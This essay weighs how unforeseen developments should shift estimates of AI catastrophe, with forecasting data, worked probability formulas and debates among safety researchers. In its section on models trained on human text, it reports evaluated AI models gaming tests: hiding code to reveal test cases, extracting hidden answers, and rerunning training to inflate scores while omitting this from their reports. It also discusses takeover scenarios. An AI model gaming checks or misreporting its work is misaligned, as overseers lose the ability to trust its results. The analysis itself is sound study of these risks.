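Experts can also miss a factor that speeds up a danger when they take an experiment as proof of safety. *Don’t Worry—It Can’t Happen* (Harrington, 1940), an article in *Scientific American*, discussed the fear that uranium might explode. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. But in an experiment with uranium under water, French physicists had found that most of the neutrons were too fast to do this, and the reaction died out. They cautioned that this might be true only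 of their experiment, but Harrington reported that most scientists thought it "very likely true in general".

The first self-sustaining chain reaction took place in Chicago on 2 December 1942, less than three years later. Physicists had changed the conditions by surrounding the uranium with a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. They also learned to make plutonium, which made a bomb possible because fast neutrons can sustain a reaction in it.

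Anders Sandberg, one of Ord's co-authors, discusses the article in a blog post, *Don't Worry*. He argues that evidence of safety under known conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change the conditions, or if the result extends smoothly to new ones. Neither was true of uranium. He adds that showing something to be impossible is reassuring only if that thing is what would make the technology dangerous. For example, AI systems may never stop making things up, but people make things up too and can still be dangerous.

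Harrington's article was right about the immediate worry: samples in a laboratory at Columbia University were not going to blow up New York. The physicist Leo Szilard had already foreseen the possibility of a chain reaction. Anderson's *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* credits him with inventing it eight years before the Chicago experiment. So this case resembles Ehrlich's dismissal of the new seeds, except that Harrington erred towards reassurance.

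Like the lists of failed forecasts of doom, these cases are hand-picked, so they can't show how common such surprises are. For AI, there is at least one large set of forecasts that people wrote down in advance.

### What forecasters expected of AI in 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the later experiment with sceptical and concerned forecasters, held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. Of the 172 questions, 38 had answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with what happened. On AI, both groups had expected much less progress:

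| What AI systems achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

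The four results in the table are closer to one big surprise than to four, since a general improvement in language models would raise every score. If a single cause produced them all, the superforecasters' figures would allow a chance as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four. If the results were independent, which they clearly aren't, the chance of all four would be about one in 32,000.

The cause may have been a factor that forecasters already knew about. Researchers knew in 2022 that larger models trained on more data got better scores, but forecasters may have underestimated how far this trend would go or how much companies would spend on it. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the tournament ended, and heavy investment followed.

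The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not underestimating technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

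Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but no better than extending the trend.

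The people who had predicted the near future best did not agree about the long-term risk, and the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. The superforecasters' larger error on AI is therefore a reason to distrust their view of how fast AI will improve, but it is weak evidence against their low estimates of catastrophe.

The people most worried about AI had not foreseen an unusually fast start either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. A larger test is due in 2030. On one of its questions, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance and the experts a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists.

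### The speed-up of late 2026

The tournament's surprises were about what AI could do, but one in November 2026 was about how fast AI was improving. The evaluation group METR had spent eleven weeks examining research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI helping with the research.

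METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the calculation includes other companies' models, and that performance on tasks with clear answers may not predict performance on messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

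A doubled pace implies a larger change in the work itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that models improve both through better methods and through more computing power. If only the methods are speeding up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, the two matter equally, so that

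rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experimental computing power).

If computing power grows as usual, doubling the rate of progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough guess is that AI now multiplies the labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

Forecasters had expected much less. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that forecasts had hardly changed at the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. After METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Under even their most aggressive model, a speed-up that large by November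 had less than a 4% chance. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, even the group member who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

The same group had recently made the opposite error, forecasting progress that was too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November they judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. The two comparisons use different measures, but a reader who relied only on the first would have revised the forecast in the wrong direction.

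The idea of AI speeding up AI research is old. I. J. Good described machines designing better machines in 1965, and Yudkowsky was planning to build one in 2001. Some people also expected the recent speed-up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's findings didn't surprise him, though he was surprised by how many people they did surprise. The speed-up is therefore a known factor that most forecasters underrated, and it belongs in the estimate based on known factors, not in the allowance for unforeseen ones.

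### What the models could not do alone

A month before METR's report, the research group Epoch AI published a much less dramatic result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and no internet access. Neither model had seen the human researchers' paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it also slowed training, and correcting for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5 found no real improvement.

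Newer models that had probably seen the paper during training did not fully match it either. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is still a bottleneck, as is having one.

The two findings are compatible because a tool can greatly speed up a team without being able to replace it. Epoch AI tested models working alone on a complete project, whereas METR measured a company where people choose the projects and AI does much of the work. METR also had information about unreleased models. But Epoch AI's test used only one research problem and is weak evidence about models a year from now. Sandberg had compared the belief that AI is too unreliable to improve itself with the belief that a chain reaction would always die out. Epoch AI's test is open to the same doubt as the French experiment, since developers are trying hard to change the conditions that produced the result.

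### When speed adds danger

A faster pace is dangerous mainly if safeguards fail to keep up. Suppose that at the old pace dangerous AI was six years away and adequate safeguards were four years away. If AI progress doubles in speed and safety work doesn't speed up, dangerous AI arrives in three years, a year before the safeguards. But if AI also speeds up safety work by a third, the safeguards are ready in three years too. Alignment experiments might well speed up that much, but passing laws and negotiating treaties probably won't.

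In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for accelerated research. METR therefore did not treat the doubled pace of research as a direct measure of danger.

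Lifland and colleagues think safeguards are lagging. They write that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their best researchers, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. They also think China could probably steal the training recipe. If they are right, the speed-up closely fits the definition of an accelerant, because it makes misalignment, theft and a reckless race all more likely at once.

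Paul Christiano, who had argued that people can learn a lot about alignment by trial and error, now thinks there may be too little time for it. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better. His alarm, like that of Lifland and colleagues, depends on a judgement about safeguards, which can't be confirmed by METR's measurement of speed.

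### Models trained on human text

People who are more hopeful about alignment point to a surprise that made things better. Older arguments often pictured engineers building an AI from scratch and then having to teach it what people value. Any gap in the instructions could be fatal, as when a machine told to eliminate cancer kills the patients. Today's models instead start by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, and they can usually tell what someone means by a request, including much that is left unsaid. On this view, training on human text made AI easier to align than the older arguments assumed, and it made several routes to misalignment less likely at once.

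Yudkowsky and others at MIRI answer that they always expected a capable AI to understand what people want, but they doubt it will act accordingly. So the hopeful claim requires both that models understand human intentions and that they are disposed to respect them.

Evidence from 2026 supports the first part better than the second. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts showed they recognised this would falsely inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left its repeats out. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour.

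METR (2026) had found more blatant cases of cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. In one, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, though it cautioned that its prompts could affect the rate.

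Cheating on a test is much less serious than trying to seize power, and it doesn't refute the claim that training on human text helped. After that training, developers reward models for completing tasks, which can teach them to do whatever scores well. This later training may partly undo the benefit of human text. If so, the benefit could shrink as developers rely more on such rewards.

The hopeful claim would be stronger if models cheated less as they got better at understanding instructions. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which was among the most capable models available when METR tested it, had the highest detected rate of cheating.

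## Which way surprises push the estimate

Unforeseen factors can make outcomes better or worse than expected. Synthetic fertiliser relieved a food shortage that Malthus had thought permanent, while reactions on polar clouds destroyed ozone that chemists had thought safe. People who argue about AI often consider only one of these possibilities. Some infer from our ignorance that confident forecasts of doom must be too high, and others that things will go worse than anyone expects.

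### Ignorance as a reason for calm

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks AI will change the world too much for anyone to foresee the result. Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, pointed out that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuel use had much idea what would follow. He therefore declined to answer predictions of extinction on their own terms and instead recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely and extinction as one distant possibility among many.

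He also gave a reason to distrust long arguments for doom. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so a story of destruction is easy to tell, while a story in which society holds together needs much more explanation. People who keep arguing about the future will therefore tend to talk themselves into pessimism, whatever the real danger. This is a better argument than the general appeal to uncertainty because it predicts an error in a particular direction. If ways out are harder to imagine than disasters, people have probably overlooked more defeaters than accelerants.

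Scott Alexander uses the name *safe uncertainty fallacy* for the argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he imagined a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. People would not conclude that the ship was harmless just because they didn't know what it would do.

Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and considered whether there are so many possible outcomes that each of them, including extinction, must be improbable. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who need uranium, or the ship might be an empty wreck. With 100 equally likely possibilities, the chance that the aliens kill everyone would be 1%, and anyone could halve it by thinking of 100 more. The estimate would depend on how finely someone divides the harmless outcomes rather than on anything about the ship.

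Alexander's own rule for total ignorance has a similar weakness. He would give a 50% probability to a statement we know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic". But suppose greeblic is one of three equally unfamiliar properties, and bloxors can have only one of them. The rule gives 50% to each, which adds up to 150%.

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, shows how far such rules can move an estimate of AI risk. He starts from the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues and gives each a 50% chance of coming true if the earlier ones fail, which makes the risk 6.25%. Adding a catch-all for other ways of surviving, also at 50%, halves the risk to 3.1%. If the catch-all turns out to contain four separate stories, each at 50%, the risk drops to 0.39%, although nobody has learned how likely any of those stories is.

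Dividing an entry can also raise the total risk. Some methods of oversight use AI to watch other AI, and Grossi assumes that these would fail if alignment had failed. If these methods make up half of all the ways oversight could succeed, oversight's chance of success drops from 50% to 25%, and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%.

Grossi's catch-all contains only ways of surviving. Suppose he had added another, also at 50%, for unforeseen factors that make destruction certain unless an unforeseen way of surviving prevents it. The risk would then have been about 27%. Someone who claims to know nothing can therefore reach a figure far below or far above 6.25%, depending on which catch-alls they include. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number, or even a range. That seems right for someone who knows nothing, but too strong for someone who has even a poor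 record of past forecasts to count.

Cowen doesn't stay agnostic either. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, and thinks it could help with other existential risks. Some people compare developing AI to boarding a plane with an unknown chance of landing, and would refuse to board. Cowen answers that we can't stay on the ground, because the long period of stability is ending anyway. That may be a reason to go ahead with AI, but it doesn't make catastrophe less likely.

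### The rocket analogy

Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the chance of error. In a 2023 podcast interview, he said he was certainly wrong about something, but that a good outcome would require him to be wrong in a way that made the problem easier. He compared AI to a first rocket. It would be no surprise if its builders had made a mistake, he said, but it would be very surprising if the mistake made the rocket go "twice as high, on half the fuel".

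In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that Yudkowsky is in the position of an outside commentator arguing that the rocket is doomed, not that of the engineer. If the commentator's reasoning contains a mistake, the rocket is more likely to fly than he says, whereas a mistake by the engineer would make it less likely to fly.

Pope can imagine one exception. Someone might start by estimating a one-in-a-million chance of survival, then find evidence that raises the estimate to one in 10,000. Losing part of that evidence would make the person more pessimistic. In the formula for a flawed argument, the fallback probability of catastrophe is here higher than the inside estimate. Pope sees no sign that Yudkowsky reasons this way, since Yudkowsky usually presents his beliefs about AI as reasons to think the risk is high.

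Pope is right about errors in the case for doom. But Yudkowsky can reply that the developers have a case too, and that if their safety plan relies on many assumptions about how AI works, a surprise is more likely to break it than to improve it. A commenter on a LessWrong transcript of a follow-up session defended him by writing that an engineering problem doesn't get solved just because it turned out to be weirder than expected.

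Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thought the rocket was a bad analogy for forecasting how hard a project will be. Someone judging a project in advance lists the problems and then looks for solutions. They can easily notice that the heat of re-entry will destroy the ship but not think of heat-resistant tiles, which makes the forecast too gloomy. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that it would be surprising to solve a problem by accident. Edison would not have picked tungsten for his light bulbs without thinking hard about filaments, and the change to tungsten took decades. Byrnes replied that Yudkowsky had been discussing a different question, how hard the whole problem would prove to be. He stressed that he was criticising the analogy, not arguing for a low risk.

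The famine forecasts support Byrnes. Ehrlich saw the problem clearly but badly underrated the solution, though plant breeders reached it through hard work, not by accident. The Castle Bravo test is an odd case for Yudkowsky, because the designers' mistake made the explosion more than twice as large as they expected from the fuel they had planned. An error can therefore make a new machine work far better than its builders intended, but this one also made the machine far more dangerous, and a pessimist about AI could fear that combination.

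Pope thinks machine learning tolerates mistakes that would destroy a rocket. A model will usually still train if developers double its size and change nothing else. He also recalls that Yudkowsky once assumed that generative adversarial networks, an image-generation method that is hard to train, could not have worked on the first try. Their inventor, Ian Goodfellow, says they worked within 24 hours. These are good examples of how easily AI systems can be made to perform well, but they are weaker evidence about alignment, because a capable model with slightly wrong aims might look like a success for a long time.

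*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong review, goes through the 43 reasons for expecting ruin that Yudkowsky published in 2022. The reviewer still agrees with most of them but found that many of the surprises since then had been welcome. Yudkowsky had written that an AI able to solve the problems we want solved would readily solve ones we don't want solved. The reviewer answers that companies spend billions of dollars on training tasks in particular fields, and that a model improves much faster in the field it trains on than elsewhere. Models also accept new instructions halfway through a task, and there had been no sudden jump in ability by April 2026.

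Yudkowsky's usual defence is that one can know where a rocket will land without knowing its path. The reviewer accepts this in principle, but notes that Christiano and others had predicted the course of AI development rather well and disagreed with Yudkowsky about the outcome. Commenters thought this too generous to Christiano, who had made mistakes of his own. One argued that each new generation of models still improves at nearly everything, and that models are best at software, which speeds up AI development, and much worse at the conceptual work needed for safety. Another pointed out that danger could stay near zero while ability rose steadily, then appear between one version and the next. Christiano has since become much more alarmed, so predicting the course of AI development well doesn't guarantee optimism about the outcome.

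### When failure is the default

In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* (2023), AI safety researcher Lauro Langosco gives a more general account of when ignorance is bad news, distinguishing two kinds of situation. Under *default success*, accidents are rare and usually require several failures at once, as in modern aviation. Under *default failure*, accidents are normal. For example, a new program usually crashes the first time it runs, and fixing one bug doesn't help if another is enough to crash it.

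First attempts typically fail by default, and so do systems that a competent adversary is trying to break. Langosco thinks advanced AI fits both descriptions. Pope disputes that there is an adversary. He argues that attackers in computer security adapt to a new defence, but no adversary looks for flaws in a training method unless the training has already produced a misaligned AI.

Langosco was answering an argument he had often heard. Alice gives a high probability of doom because every plausible scenario she has considered ends badly. Bob replies that people are poor at predicting new technology, so her estimate must be overconfident. Langosco had seen this exchange between people whose estimates were 10% and 0.5%, and between people whose estimates were 90% and 10%. He thinks Alice and Bob agree about how uncertain the future is but disagree about which outcome to expect by default. If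 a company's head of security believes its system is insecure, learning that she doesn't fully understand the system shouldn't reassure anyone.

His other example is the people who said in February 2020 that Covid had about a 90% chance of becoming a disaster. They got many details wrong, but the details mattered little. A high estimate can remain reasonable despite many surprises if few of them would change the outcome. Cowen's argument doesn't account for this. Many scenarios that are each improbable may all end with AI killing everyone.

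Whether success or failure is the default needs its own argument, though. One commenter inferred default success from commercial technologies, nearly all of which have turned out fine, with exceptions such as leaded petrol. That inference again depends on the choice of reference class. Assuming default failure may also settle only part of the question. In a LessWrong discussion of *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, commenters compared advanced AI to a bomb made from an untried chemical. Disarming the bomb might be hopeless, but perhaps nobody can manufacture the chemical, or it wouldn't react. So a person can be sure that the bomb would be hard to disarm but quite unsure whether it will ever exist.

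Langosco seems wrong to say that moving from an estimate of 30% to 90% doesn't take much more trust in the argument for AI risk. His reason is that an estimate of 30% already relies heavily on the argument, but he also puts the baseline risk from a new technology close to zero. If that baseline is the fallback probability, the estimate can't be higher than the trust placed in the argument, so the minimum trust needed also rises from 30% to 90%.

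He does accept that doubt should lower a very high estimate. He illustrates this, using numbers that are not his own, with an estimator who starts from an inside estimate of 99% and then considers being wrong. Most technical surprises would be bad, because a safety researcher who has misjudged what the first advanced AI looks like is badly prepared for it. But regulation might add ten years, or interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, might go unusually well. The estimator gives these and other good surprises a combined probability of about 10%, which lowers the estimate to 90%.

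Bad surprises hardly matter here because the estimate is already so high. If good surprises have a 10% chance and prevent the catastrophe, an estimate of 99% falls to 0.9 × 0.99, or 89.1%. Even if bad surprises made catastrophe certain in every other case, the figure would rise only to 90%. So the estimate goes down even if Langosco is right that almost all surprises are bad. He thinks people who give high estimates have usually made this correction already, in which case making it again would count the good surprises twice.

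Titotal, who had found the unstated premise in Soares's list, replied to Langosco by treating success as the default. On this view, doom requires that people develop highly intelligent AI, that it rebels, that it wins, and that it then kills or enslaves everyone. A 90% chance of doom requires a probability of about 97% at each of these four steps, and titotal doesn't think the evidence is nearly strong enough to support that.

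Langosco objected that this holds only if the steps are independent. Titotal replied that each figure was conditional on the earlier steps having happened, and gave the example of a triathlon. If an athlete has a 95% chance of finishing the swim, a 96% chance of then finishing the cycling, and a 99% chance of then finishing the run, they have about a 90% chance of finishing all three. Langosco agreed, but the two still differed about which step was doubtful. Langosco was least sure that anyone would build far-superhuman AI within about 30 years, and nearly sure that it would win if it rebelled. Titotal thought such AI was likely to be built but extremely unlikely to win.

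The 97% looks demanding partly because the story is divided into four steps. Two steps would require 95% each, and eight would require 98.7% each. Titotal's triathlon also contains a better argument for a reserve. If the athlete turns out to have a broken leg, all three probabilities drop at once, even though each was already conditional on completing the stage before. The injury is a common-mode defeater, and anyone who multiplied the probabilities without considering injuries left it out.

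### Equal allowances on both sides

Sempere thought unknowns would mostly delay advanced AI, as a pandemic or a war could by disrupting the supply of chips, though he granted that some would push the other way. He also thought that the higher someone's estimate was, the more unknowns should pull it back towards 50%.

A delay lowers an estimate only if it moves the catastrophe past the deadline or gives people time to prevent it. A five-year delay could move a catastrophe from 2068 to 2073, making a forecast of catastrophe by 2070 wrong without saving anyone. The listed factors also include pandemics and wars. Forecasters in 2022 expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The idea that surprises pull estimates towards 50% is more useful, and simple arithmetic shows when this happens.

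Let b be the probability that an unforeseen defeater is real, and a the probability that an unforeseen accelerant is. Suppose the two are independent, that a defeater always prevents catastrophe, and that an accelerant makes it certain unless there is a defeater. If p is the inside estimate, then

P(catastrophe) = (1 − b)(p + a(1 − p)).

The factor 1 − b is the chance that no defeater exists. The term a(1 − p) covers cases in which humanity would have survived the listed routes but an accelerant exists.

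If the defeater and the accelerant each have a 20% chance, an inside estimate of 92% falls to 75%, and one of 5% rises to 19%. As with any reserve, the shift depends on how much room the estimate has to move in each direction. At 92%, the defeater removes 18.4 percentage points and the accelerant adds 1.3. At 5%, the defeater removes 1 point and the accelerant adds 15.2.

If an accelerant would instead override a defeater, the formula becomes

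P(catastrophe) = a + (1 − a)(1 − b)p.

The results are a few points higher, but the pattern is the same:

| Inside estimate | Defeater overrides | Accelerant overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 23% |
| 20% | 29% | 33% |
| 50% | 48% | 52% |
| 80% | 67% | 71% |
| 92% | 75% | 79% |
| 99% | 79% | 83% |

Somewhere in the middle the two allowances cancel. To find the point when the defeater overrides, set a equal to b and P(catastrophe) equal to p:

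p = (1 − b)(p + b(1 − p)), which gives p = (1 − b) / (2 − b).

With allowances of 20% on each side, the two cancel at an inside estimate of 0.8/1.8, or 44%, if the defeater overrides the accelerant. If the accelerant overrides, they cancel at 1/(2 − b), or 56%, where b is the size of each allowance. If a defeater and an accelerant neutralise each other and leave the inside estimate standing, equal allowances cancel at exactly 50%, whatever their size. Equal allowances therefore lower high estimates and raise low ones, much as Sempere expected.

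Smaller allowances change the estimate less. With 10% on each side and the defeater overriding, an estimate of 92% falls to 84% and one of 5% rises to 13%. The calculation is a special case of the fallback formula. With 20% on each side, there is a 36% chance that at least one unforeseen factor is real, and the probability of catastrophe in that case is 44%.

### Accelerants that fall short of certainty

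The rise from 5% to 19% depends heavily on the assumption that an accelerant makes catastrophe certain. For that to be true, the accelerant would have to block every way of surviving. For example, if a discovery let anyone build superhuman AI on a laptop, bans and oversight would probably fail, but the AI might still be easy to align.

Suppose an accelerant only doubles the risk, from 5% to 10%. With 20% on each side and the defeater overriding, the total is

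0.8 × (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10%) = 4.8%.

The allowances now lower the low estimate slightly. With these numbers, an accelerant has to multiply the risk by more than 2.25 to outweigh the defeater. A sceptic who thinks unforeseen factors usually have modest effects can therefore make equal allowances and keep an estimate near 5%.

But weakening only the accelerant would be unfair, since the factors that prevented famine were not complete defeaters either. One way to treat the two alike is to give them equal and opposite effects on the odds. Suppose an accelerant multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 10, a defeater divides them by 10, and the two cancel out if both are real. With a 20% chance of each, an estimate of 92% falls to 87% and one of 5% rises to 9%. The estimates move in the same directions as before, but by much less.

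The independence assumption is doubtful too, because one development can help at first and do harm later. Grossi suggests that accidents at nuclear plants frightened people into cutting research, which delayed safer reactors. He imagines a public scare leading to an AI ban that later fails. Research would have largely stopped in the meantime, leaving people with outdated methods for controlling a powerful AI when it appeared. Counting the ban only as a defeater would leave out this later harm.

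### When the allowances should differ

The arithmetic allows a and b to differ. The historical cases gave a rough range for b, but there is no comparable count for a. How much the difference matters depends on the initial estimate. The following figures use the formula in which an accelerant makes catastrophe certain unless a defeater overrides it.

| Accelerants (a) | Defeaters (b) | From 92% | From 5% |
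|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 74% | 12% |
| 20% | 20% | 75% | 19% |
| 40% | 20% | 76% | 34% |
| 20% | 10% | 84% | 22% |
| 20% | 40% | 56% | 14% |

Quadrupling the allowance for accelerants raises the high estimate by 2 points and nearly triples the low one. People with high estimates therefore need to argue that unforeseen defeaters are very improbable, because arguing that surprises are mostly bad gains them little. Someone who allows 20% for accelerants and wants to stay at 92% can allow only 1.7% for defeaters, a ratio of about 12 to 1. For someone at 5%, the imbalance is reversed, and a 1.3% allowance for accelerants is enough to offset 20% for defeaters.

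Yudkowsky's rocket analogy is the best-known argument for a ratio like 12 to 1, but an analogy can't establish that number. Researchers could get some evidence by deliberately making mistakes when training small models, then checking whether the models behave slightly worse or fail badly. The analogy would look like a good one if most mistakes did great harm and the harm grew with the models' ability, but Pope would have the better case if most mistakes did little harm.

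A record of past surprises would also help, if someone chose the list before deciding which way each item counted. Among the examples so far, training on human text and the gradual pace of progress up to early 2026 made some routes to catastrophe look less likely, while cheating by capable models and the later speed-up in research made others look more likely. All of these were at least partly foreseeable, so they are indirect evidence about factors that nobody has listed.

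Doubts about different parts of an argument can also push in different directions. Langosco is unsure what abilities the first AI to surpass human scientists will have, and this makes him more pessimistic, because a safety plan built on a particular guess will probably fail. He thinks governments probably won't delay AI by more than ten years, but he is unsure, and this doubt makes him more hopeful. Before choosing a and b, an estimator can check which way doubt about each main premise pushes the estimate.

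Perhaps the most practical guide to which way surprises will push an estimate is how hard people have searched on each side. If Sempere is right that the case for AI risk has received much more work than the case against, the people who made it have probably found a larger share of the accelerants than of the defeaters, so a larger b is reasonable for their estimates. A developer's report on the safety of its own model needs the opposite adjustment, because its writers had strong reasons to look for evidence that the model was safe.
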